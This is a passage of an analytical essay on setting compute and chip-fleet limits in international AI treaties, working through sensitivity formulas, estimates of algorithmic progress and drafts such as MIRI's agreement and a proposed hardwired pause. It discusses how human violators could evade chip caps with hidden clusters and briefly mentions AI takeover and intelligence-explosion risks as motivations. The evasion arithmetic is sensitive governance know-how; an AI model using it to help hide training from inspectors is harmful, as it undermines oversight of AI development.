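The fleet size, N = kC / (R × U × T), is equally sensitive to every term in the formula. Doubling k doubles the fleet, and doubling U or T halves it, whatever the other values are. How far each assumption can move the figure therefore depends on the width of its plausible range, measured as the highest value divided by the lowest. Going from 30% to 60% utilisation halves the fleet, as does going from a one-year window to two years.

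### The spread for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP

The ranges in this example are illustrative. Let k run from 1, for a violator who copies a known recipe, to 4, slightly below the lowest ratio in the spending data. Let U run from 30% to 50% and T from 90 days to three years, and keep the peak speed at the H100's 990 trillion FLOP/s. The largest fleet combines the high k with the low U and the short T:

N = 4 × 10²⁶ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 173,000 H100-equivalents

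The smallest combines the opposite values:

N = 10²⁶ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 × 9.47 × 10⁷) ≈ 2,100 H100-equivalents

The first fleet is 81 times the second. The table varies one assumption at a time from the base case (k = 1, U = 40%, T = 90 days).

| Assumption varied | Range | H100-equivalents | Largest ÷ smallest | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time window | 3 years to 90 days | 2,700 to 32,500 | 12.2 | 74% |
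| Research multiplier | 1 to 4 | 32,500 to 130,000 | 4 | 23% |
| Utilisation | 50% to 30% | 26,000 to 43,300 | 1.7 | 3% |
| All three | as above | 2,100 to 173,000 | 81 | 100% |

The last column gives each assumption's share of the variance of ln N. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so if the three assumptions are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, each contributes variance in proportion to the square of ln(highest ÷ lowest). The squares are 6.25 for the window, 1.92 for research and 0.26 for utilisation, and dividing each by their total of 8.43 gives the shares.

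These shares depend on the ranges. If k can go up to 10, as the estimate for OpenAI suggests, research accounts for 45% of the spread and the window for 53%. If the window can last five years, its share rises to 81%. Utilisation's share stays small in both cases. It reaches 9% if the utilisation range starts at 20%, the value suggested earlier for a company's quota, and 18% if it starts at Beam's 13%. Even then, utilisation contributes less to the spread than the time window does, so negotiators have more reason to settle the window first.

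### When the assumptions move together

If the assumptions are independent, extreme combinations are rare. Four-fifths of the combinations give a fleet of between about 6,200 and 59,000 accelerators. The top of that range is 9.5 times the bottom, compared with 81 times when all combinations are included.

In practice, k probably rises with T, because a single developer who allows more time for a programme will tend to fit more research into it. Their effects on fleet size then partly cancel. If k rises steadily from 1 at 90 days to 4 at three years, the fleet at 40% utilisation falls only from 32,500 to 10,700, and the middle four-fifths of combinations span a factor of just 2.6.

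Comparing different kinds of developer gives the opposite pattern. A company racing its competitors has a short window and does its own research, while a patient violator has a long window and copies, so k falls as T rises. The two effects then reinforce each other, and the middle four-fifths of fleet sizes span a factor of 22. Research also runs at lower utilisation, which widens the spread a little further. Correlation cannot push the fleet outside the range of 2,100 to 173,000, but it changes how often fleets near either end occur.

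An official setting a quota can use this by taking all three values from the same real developer. Probabilities are less helpful to an inspector enforcing a ban, because violators will choose whatever window suits them. The inspector should therefore use the cautious end of every range at once, which gives a figure of 2,100 here, or about 1,300 with a five-year window and no chip failures.

### A fixed limit gets looser every year

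Performing 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days will still take 32,500 H100-equivalents in 2030. But the limit is meant to hold back capabilities, and better training methods produce more capability per operation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes this improvement from evasion. A developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, but better methods let a developer use less compute without losing capability.

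Suppose that methods improve a-fold a year, meaning that the compute needed for a given capability falls to 1/a of its previous value every year. To keep the same capability out of reach after t years, the fleet limit has to shrink to

**N(t) = N₀ / aᵗ**

If a is 3, the base case's 32,500 H100-equivalents become 10,800 after one year, 3,600 after two and 1,200 after three. The three-year drop is the same as would result from lowering the FLOP limit from 10²⁶ to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ with the rest of the formula unchanged. Four years of threefold progress reduce the figure by a factor of 81, which is as much as all the disputed assumptions in the example move it combined.

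If the authority instead leaves the limit at 32,500 chips, then after three years a fleet just below it can do what would have taken about 880,000 chips at the start.

A limit also has to last until someone revises it. If progress is threefold a year and reviews come every two years, a fleet figure of 32,500 would be nine times too high by the first review, so a cautious drafter would start at 3,600. Negotiation adds to the delay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff drafted the *International Agreement*, imagined its proposal taking effect one to two years after publication, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites improvement during that period as one reason for choosing low limits. At threefold a year, that wait alone would justify a fleet figure three to nine times lower.

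### Three estimates of the rate

Everything now depends on a, and the published estimates are far apart.

The figure of about three comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with results on the same collections of text, and started from a standard equation for how badly a model predicts the next word:

error = A / P^α + B / D^β

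Here P is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The model also lets each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, at constant rates estimated from the data. Training compute is proportional to P × D, so adding the two rates gives the rate for compute. The compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year (interval roughly 1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to three.

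The estimate covers only pretraining, and it can't separate better algorithms from better training text. It also relies on old tests, because newer ones rarely stay hard long enough to show a trend.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the last problem by combining 38 tests into one capability scale covering 179 models. They assumed that

capability = b × ln(training compute) + q

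where b measures how much capability extra compute buys and q is the quality of the methods and data. Models in one family share the same methods, so comparing a family's large and small members gives b. Usable data existed for only three families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and the average b was 0.168. Among the most capable models over time, q rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore

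a = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because b is in the denominator of an exponent, modest errors in it have large effects. The estimated improvement is fourfold a year using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone. The full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues say they are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher used a much simpler method. He took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each score, he listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the training compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted by his judgement of which lines were most informative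 gives a 57-fold fall, which he rounds to 60.

Some of these lines are based on only two or three models, and the yearly rates range from about 2 to 30,000. The steepest line starts with Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores with far less compute, according to the estimates Scher used. Scher concedes that nobody made that much algorithmic progress in a week. When he excluded Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B in reply to a critic, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. His overall estimate for catching up is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

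### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a better method. The threefold estimate leaves out everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that produces "reasoning" models. Scher includes the gains from such training but not its compute, and he scores each model at its highest reasoning effort. Newer models therefore appear to need less training compute partly because they use more compute when they answer.

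He also includes distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, while the main sixfold estimate excludes them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled model that kept 97% of a larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

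The estimated rate of progress also depends on whether a study follows the average model or the one that needs the least compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows this with a single set of 809 models. Progress shared across the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or three- to fourfold a year. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, the least compute that any major developer needed for a fixed low score fell 50-fold, or about 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. The same dataset therefore gives rates close to all three of the competing estimates, depending on which models are counted.

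The 8,000-fold drop is probably partly due to chance and to models tuned for the test. Searching for the model that reached a score with the least compute tends to pick out models whose compute was underestimated or whose developers trained them on similar questions.

Inspectors still have a reason to watch the models that need the least compute for their capability, since a skilled violator will use better methods than average. The right rate also depends on the limit's purpose. The faster catch-up rates are relevant if the limit is meant to stop others from reaching a level that existing models already have, because a violator with access to those models can learn from their outputs. If the limit is meant to prevent capabilities that no model has yet, the slower rates are a better guide, because there is no larger model to learn from.

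### Methods that only pay off at scale

All three estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, but experiments suggest that the proportion can grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern language models with LSTMs, the standard design before the Transformer. According to Epoch AI's review, the modern design needed about a sixth of the compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26th at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the saving would be more than 20,000-fold.

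Most of the saving came from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The saving from these changes grew as developers trained larger models, even without further inventions. At 10²³ FLOP, it averages about 2.2-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts algorithmic progress at only about 1.6-fold a year, based on later experiments that held data and model size fixed.

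These results are a reason for caution about the high estimates, but a serious weakness is that the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result for 10²³ extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out gains from reinforcement learning and didn't directly test better data, which may account for the larger part of recent progress.

Scale-dependence means that aᵗ may overstate how far a fleet limit has to fall, because a violator with an ever smaller fleet would be training at scales where modern methods save less. Ho and colleagues (2024) warn that their data give no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones by using every modern innovation.

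The table applies each rate to the base case. The last column gives the time until the calculated fleet size falls to a single H100, at which point a fleet limit would be pointless.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 20,300 | 12,700 | 7,900 | 22 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 10,800 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 9.5 |
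| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 5,400 | 900 | 150 | 5.8 |
| Epoch AI's review | 10× | 3,200 | 320 | 32 | 4.5 |
| Scher, median | 16× | 2,000 | 130 | 8 | 3.7 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 540 | 9 | under 1 | 2.5 |

The later columns are arithmetic rather than forecasts. No one has shown that a single H100 could match a 10²⁶ FLOP training run after two and a half years of progress, and the scale-dependence results make this unlikely.

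The tenfold rate is Ho's best guess in the review, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he admits that this guess might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, but it cites a 2024 study whose interval appears to be the one above, so it probably adds no separate evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates threefold from falling prices for running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, but the rate for training models could be different. In the most recent comparison, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that the estimates still differ by an order of magnitude.

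A drafter who needs a number for a prohibition today could reasonably plan for tenfold. The threefold figure is based on pretraining methods up to 2023 and omits much of the improvement since. The sixtyfold figure relies too heavily on a few unusual models.

### Faster chips

As chips improve, the number of physical chips needed for a given amount of compute falls, in the base case from 32,500 H100s to 8,000 Rubins. A limit stated in H100-equivalents stays the same, because it already accounts for the speed of each chip.

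From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, dense 16-bit speed per chip rose from 990 to 4,000 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.4-fold a year. 8-bit speed rose about 1.7-fold a year. If the 16-bit trend continues, about 11,400 of the newest chips three years from now will match 32,500 of today's newest chips. A rule that counts physical chips therefore needs rewriting for each generation, even if training methods do not change.

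Published rates of hardware progress usually show how fast a fleet gets cheaper, not how fast it gets smaller. The 1.3-fold a year that Scher and Thiergart use and the 1.49-fold a year since 2023 in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) are both gains in performance per dollar. They don't show how many fewer chips a fleet needs, because a chip can become faster and more expensive at the same time. Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI found that price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

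Gains from better methods and better chips multiply. If methods improve threefold a year and chips follow the 16-bit performance trend, the base-case capability would need only about 105 of the newest chips after three years. Each would equal about 11.5 H100s, so the fleet would still amount to 1,200 H100-equivalents. If price-performance keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the hardware cost of that capability would fall about 89-fold over the same three years.

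### If research is banned

Every estimate of a comes from a period when thousands of people were free to improve training methods, publish them and test them on growing fleets. An agreement that restricts research would remove some of these conditions, so a should fall. MIRI expects compute to track capability more closely under its agreement for this reason, but gives no figure for the remaining rate. If software improved by 50% a year, as Rahman assumed it would under a strict treaty, the base case would be about 9,600 H100-equivalents after three years.

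A rough calculation shows how little anyone can say. In Tadepalli's economic model of AI research, the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to a power λ between 0 and 1. The power is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts, in which case losing some of them costs less than their share of the work. If a ban cuts research to a fraction f of its former level, the yearly improvement changes from a to

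a^(f^λ)

At f = 10%, the upper end of Scher's informal guess for the effect of criminal penalties, the base-case figure after three years varies tenfold depending on a and λ. If a was 3 and λ is 1, methods improve by only 12% a year under the ban, and the figure is 23,400. If a was 16 and λ is 0.5, they improve 2.4-fold a year, and the figure is 2,300. This range does not include uncertainty about f itself.

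The limit on compute could slow progress further by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Capability then eventually stops growing once compute does, however good the algorithms become. But the paper also offers a less reassuring explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building large models. Under a cap they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work at small scale, and nobody knows how many exist.

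A violator can also become more compute-efficient without any new research. Mertens and colleagues found that, even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. Some of that gap is noise or specialisation, but the rest comes from techniques that somebody already has.

If AI systems take over much of the research, the remaining rate of algorithmic progress will be hard to estimate by counting human researchers. *The Closing Window* warns that restrictions aimed at people would then be far less effective, and it classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

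An authority could measure the progress it permits, for example by recording each year how much compute licensed developers need to reach a fixed set of test scores, and lower the fleet figure as that amount falls. It would have no such record of secret research, which could let a smaller hidden fleet reach the same capability.

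## Fleet and cluster limits in treaty proposals

Some draft agreements set two limits side by side, one on the FLOP in a training run and one on hardware, given as a number of chips or as a speed in FLOP/s. The pair implies a time window, whether or not the drafters had one in mind. If S is the highest combined peak speed a site may have, it takes the place of N × R in the fleet formula, and the shortest run that can reach the limit lasts

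**T = C / S**

This assumes perfect utilisation and no research. At utilisation U, a real run takes 1/U times as long, or 2.5 times as long at 40% utilisation.

### Sixteen H100s

The draft treaty by MIRI's staff, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the base-case limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP require advance approval and monitoring, while smaller runs are allowed freely. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

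According to MIRI, 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI does not state the utilisation behind this figure, but one can work it out. The combined peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴, or 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so

T = 10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 730 days

No real run uses 100% of an accelerator's 16-bit peak, but 50% of its 8-bit peak is the same speed. MIRI probably assumed 8-bit training, because the draft's cost estimates use 50% utilisation in 8-bit. At 40% of 16-bit peak, the run takes five years.

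Assuming the faster speed is the cautious choice for a prohibition, and published results suggest that it leaves some margin. Sixteen chips would need about 5.1 years at the 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip that DeepSeek-V3 achieved in mostly 8-bit training, and 3.6 years at 558 trillion, the best speed among the H100 runs described earlier.

Newer chips could use up that margin, depending on how inspectors count them. Four Rubin chips equal about 16 H100s by 16-bit speed. But Rubin is more than four times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so those four chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 11 months at 50% of 8-bit peak. If inspectors counted by 8-bit speed, the limit would allow only one Rubin chip.

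The draft's other two limits are much easier to break with 16 chips. At the speed that gives the 730-day figure, the cluster passes the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models in 73 days. At 40% of 16-bit peak, it takes 18 days and six months respectively. Someone with a legal cluster could therefore download an existing model and train it past the limit within a few months. To enforce either rule, an authority would have to rely on honest declarations, informants or chance discovery.

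The limit also applies to each cluster separately, so it does not cap the number of clusters. Ten clusters of 16 H100s in ten buildings could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if their owner could make them work together at full efficiency.

### Why MIRI chose such low limits

MIRI's main reason for setting a low limit is that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a dangerous system. MIRI's staff acknowledge that a low limit deprives the world of useful AI, but they would rather set it too low than too high. They don't consider today's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense, but they think these models may be close, since companies say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is lower than the training compute of some near-frontier models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

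MIRI set the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would take nearly ten months to reach 10²² FLOP.

MIRI describes both numbers as gambles. The 10²⁴ limit is a bet that nobody can train a superintelligence with that much compute, using the methods and data available when the agreement begins. To enforce the condition about methods, inspectors would check that monitored runs use only methods on an approved list. The 10²² threshold is a bet that runs below it, which nobody would check, are safe even if they use methods discovered later through illegal research.

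The hundredfold gap between the two numbers is therefore a safety margin against efficiency gains from secret research. If 10²⁴ FLOP is only just safe with the old methods, 10²² FLOP becomes unsafe once secret research makes training 100 times as efficient. That would take 4.2 years if efficiency tripled each year, and 11 years at the 50% annual progress that Rahman assumed under a strict treaty. The legal 16-chip cluster weakens this protection because it can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, using the new methods, without inspection.

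Higher limits would be easier to monitor. MIRI's staff accept that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips, but they give this little weight. They concede that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable", and add that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it.

A longer run gives an employee more time to disclose it, but it does not make 16 chips easier to notice. The run is also inexpensive. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around a million dollars, based on renting B200s. Buying 16 H100s costs half as much, and two years of electricity adds only about $28,000, at roughly one kilowatt per chip and ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

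The drafters don't expect the 16-chip limit to last if research continues. With threefold progress a year, they write, the size of cluster that needs monitoring would also fall threefold a year, from 16 H100s to five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and the drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. This is one of their main arguments for restricting research. They also worry that the limit could fall suddenly. By the estimate they cite, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, and another such advance would take the limit from 16 chips to two with little warning.

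Even if a research ban succeeds, 16 might not remain the right cluster limit. The plan in *The Closing Window*, which also combines a training limit with a cluster limit, lets people keep running existing models because those are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone created a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor small clusters that could run it. The cluster limit would then depend on the model's memory needs instead of T. A model the size of Beam, with 501 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and would fit on seven 80-gigabyte H100s.

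### The objection that 16 is too few

One reader of the draft's announcement thought the limit too strict. The largest training runs take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 16 H100s at 50% of 16-bit peak would need 1,981 years to match one. Since no existing model had caused a catastrophe, the reader argued, the agreement should aim for something like 50 years to reach the frontier, with an allowance for methods ten times as efficient. That gives

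N = (5 × 10²⁶ / 10) / (10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 1.58 × 10⁹) ≈ 64 H100s

One of the drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of C, since the draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 5 × 10²⁶. The drafter also preferred to use 8-bit speeds. These two changes account for the whole difference, since dividing 1,981 years by 500 for the lower limit and by 2 for the faster arithmetic gives about two years.

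The reader's method gives only 32 chips when it uses 8-bit speeds. Its tenfold allowance for better methods is also small for a 50-year window. Progress of threefold a year would use it up in about two years, and progress of 50% a year in less than six. So the argument for 64 chips holds only if the research ban works almost perfectly, in which case the danger behind MIRI's low limit is smaller too.

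Another commenter said that 16 chips have too little memory for a frontier training run. That is true for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but not for one at the draft's limit. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, and a common training set-up uses around 16 bytes per parameter, so they can hold roughly 80 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on two trillion tokens takes 6 × 80 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹², or nearly 10²⁴ FLOP.

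The reader did identify a real drawback, though. Because methods may improve and nobody can say where the danger begins, the draft would ban new models at a scale its own drafters consider safe today. Whether the ban is justified depends on how likely one thinks a much better method is to appear, and fleet-size calculations cannot determine that likelihood.

### Two limits of 10²⁷ FLOP

Two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025), allow far larger runs and state the hardware limit as a speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals, both prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP. But *A Narrow Path* prohibits hardware faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, while *Keep the Future Human* sets the limit at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The speeds above which hardware requires a licence also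 differ tenfold.

The table converts the hardware limits to H100s by 16-bit speed and gives the shortest run that reaches each proposal's FLOP limit.

| Proposal | FLOP limit | Hardware limit | H100s | At peak speed | At 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, monitored | 10²² | 16 H100s | 16 | 7 days | 18 days |
| MIRI, prohibited | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | 16 | 2 years | 5 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, licensed | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 101 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
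| *A Narrow Path*, prohibited | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,100 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre, licensed | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,010 | 116 days | 289 days |
| Aguirre, prohibited | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | 116 days | 289 days |

Both proposals keep the same window for licensed and prohibited runs. The drafters may have had a window in mind, or they may just have multiplied both numbers by 100.

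Since C is the same in both, ten times the hardware takes a tenth of the time. The comparison doesn't include the drafters' reasons, but the two windows would suit different purposes. A company that filled its hardware allowance under *A Narrow Path* and ran it at 40% utilisation would perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is 3% of the 10²⁷ FLOP at which the ban applies, and would reach 13% after a year. The speed limit would therefore constrain such a company long before the ban did. Reaching the ban would take eight years of training, which would give inspectors plenty of time to notice.

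Under Aguirre's limits, the same company could use its whole allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP in about nine and a half months. That is near the longest training run that makes commercial sense, so the speed limit hardly restricts lawful work. It also does little to prevent violations, because a licensed company that ran a legal number of chips for a full year would exceed the allowance by about a quarter.

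Aguirre's window gets even shorter if the speed limit refers to 16-bit arithmetic and a developer trains in a faster format. A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit would allow a site to hold 25,000 Rubin chips, and training on them in 8-bit would cut the shortest run from 116 days to 26. If the limit refers to the fastest format a chip offers, the site could hold only about 2,900 Rubins, and a company training in 16-bit would reach only about a ninth of the limit.

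The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to each site or to everything one owner has. Ten sites that each comply with *A Narrow Path* have a combined speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which cuts the time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP from 3.2 years to 116 days, the same as under Aguirre's limit.

A speed limit also restricts how many copies of a finished model a site can run at once, or how fast each copy works. A drafter who worried mainly about this could choose 10²⁰ FLOP/s without considering training time. If so, the 116 days would be a coincidence.

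Despite its much lower limits, MIRI's draft looks comparatively weak in its licensing tiers, because the largest unlicensed site could complete a prohibited run sooner. At peak speed, the run would take 317 years under *A Narrow Path*, 32 years under Aguirre's proposal and two years under MIRI's draft. MIRI set the prohibited compute total a thousand times lower than the others did, but it could not lower the unlicensed chip limit by the same factor without regulating individual graphics cards.

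### Choosing the window first

A drafter could also start from the time window T and work back to the hardware. In nuclear arms control, such a window is called breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make the material for a bomb after deciding to break the rules. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more, so that other governments could respond.

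With a breakout time of one year and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a country could have no more than 8,000 H100s if they run at 40% of 16-bit peak, or 3,200 at 50% of 8-bit peak. The count has to include every training-capable chip in the country, monitored or not, because a government that openly leaves an agreement can expel the inspectors and use all the chips.

MIRI's draft does not limit the size of monitored facilities, so none of its cluster limits provides this kind of protection. A country with 100,000 H100s in such facilities could expel the inspectors and pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. In theory it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, although no one could usefully spread such a small run over that many chips.

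The drafters write that if governments dismantled all existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to let the chips exist so that people can keep using current models, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to deter a breakout. This trade is defensible, but it means that the 16-chip threshold protects only against hidden clusters.

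Breakout time also shrinks if the number of chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a pause between the United States and China in which inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Even if both countries comply, compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret advance would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In the formula, N rises while C stays fixed. If each country's stock of chips doubled every year, a breakout time of one year at the start of a five-year pause would be 11 days at the end. An agreement that depends on having time to respond would therefore need a cap on each country's total stock, which cluster limits don't provide.

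The forum post *AI breakout time* gives a separate reason to stop early. Existing models help researchers develop their successors, so each step towards dangerous capabilities takes less time than the one before. If an agreement freezes AI at a higher level, a violator can reach those capabilities sooner. In the formula, better models would shorten T for the same fleet, either by reducing the compute still needed or by making each researcher more productive.

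This is a stronger argument for stopping soon than for a low FLOP limit. MIRI's draft would let people keep using models from before the agreement, including those trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A violator could get help from these models whatever the limit on new runs.

### The hardwired pause

The largest fleet figure in this debate comes from a working paper that more than two dozen researchers published in early October 2026. Two of them told Nautilus that the group proposes a "hardwired" pause of about ten years in training frontier models. Manufacturers would switch from making training-capable chips to making inference-only chips.

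Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, three members of the group, summarised the argument in an opinion article published in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* and in English in Mint. They accept that an evader who trains a small model on one computer may be undetectable. But they write that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model at a scale significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra.

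The article gives no research multiplier or utilisation, and its time window is imprecise. Its claim can be read as anything from 200,000 chips for six months (100,000 chip-years) to 900,000 chips for three years (2.7 million chip-years), a 27-fold range.

Fithian told Nautilus that Astra's training probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which is at least 33,000 to 50,000 chip-years. For a rough test, one can scale this up without knowing the chips' speed or utilisation, as long as the evader has similar chips and uses them about as well. The table gives the number of chips an evader would need for a final run with one, three or ten times as much compute as Astra.

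| Compute | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Astra | 33,000–50,000 | 11,000–17,000 | 3,300–5,000 |
| 3 times as much | 100,000–150,000 | 33,000–50,000 | 10,000–15,000 |
| 10 times as much | 330,000–500,000 | 110,000–170,000 | 33,000–50,000 |

The claim holds if "significantly beyond" means about ten times Astra's compute and the evader wants to finish within three years. The claimed figure is too high for an evader who aims for three times Astra's compute and can wait three years, or for one who spends the whole pause on a single run. Permanent chip failures of 5% a year would raise the ten-year figures by only about a quarter. The table assumes k = 1, which is the cautious choice for a prohibition.

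An evader is more plausibly patient here than in most cases, because during a pause it has no lawful competitor to beat and no faster training chips to wait for. Eichengreen and colleagues rely on the difficulty of convincing the world for so long that so many chips are doing something else, such as serving customers. That argument is good for 300,000 chips but weaker for 40,000 chips doing one slow run in the background, because the evader would have to explain away a smaller share of the country's computing.

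Better training methods are the other weak point. Eichengreen and colleagues say that how long the pause could last depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. At the start, a capability that requires ten times Astra's compute would take 330,000 to 500,000 chip-years. After five years of improvement at 50% a year, it would take 44,000 to 66,000 chip-years, a little more than Astra itself took. If efficiency instead tripled each year, it would take only 1,400 to 2,100 after five years, and the figure of hundreds of thousands of chips would no longer be meaningful. The article doesn't propose a ban on research into methods, but it suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work. The rules for those sites would therefore partly determine how fast methods improve.

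MIRI's fleet of sixteen H100s would provide 32 chip-years over two years, whereas a run with ten times Astra's training compute would take more than 10,000 times as many. Both figures can be right, because they describe different violations. Fithian told Nautilus that any discussion of verification has to start with the scale of violation one would need to worry about. He thinks that scale favours verification, since an evader would have to outdo the current frontier. MIRI worries that a much smaller run could become dangerous after a few improvements in method, and therefore sets a limit so low that the number of chips needed to break it would hardly hinder an evader.

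The same remarks show how quickly a fixed limit can go out of date. Astra's training took 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if its chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of 16-bit peak, or 0.9 to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP if they were as fast as B200s. The higher range is around the level that *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre proposed to prohibit in 2025.

### A cap on a share of the fleet

Some recent proposals limit what companies use compute for, rather than FLOP or chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. Companies would then move compute from research that makes models more capable to serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example disclosure, capability research takes up 64% of a company's compute. Larsen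 and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year.

The number of chips allowed by a percentage cap depends on how many the company has. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million H100s could use 150,000 of them for capabilities research. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 20 days. With k = 10, they would complete the whole development programme for a training run of that size in about six and a half months.

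The permitted fleet also grows as the company adds chips. Going from 64% to 15% cuts the permitted fleet by a factor of 4.3, but a company that doubled its chips every year would regain the original permitted fleet after about two years. Larsen and Dean write that the year the cap gains would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to put a more durable regime in place.

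They name two candidates, their own group's "Plan A" and MIRI's proposal, which they call "Plan S". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also recommends trying to negotiate one of these with China. He expects that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. If he is right, a hidden cluster could run for much longer than 730 days. Over ten years, 16 H100s at MIRI's assumed speed would perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the draft's limit and about as much as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B.

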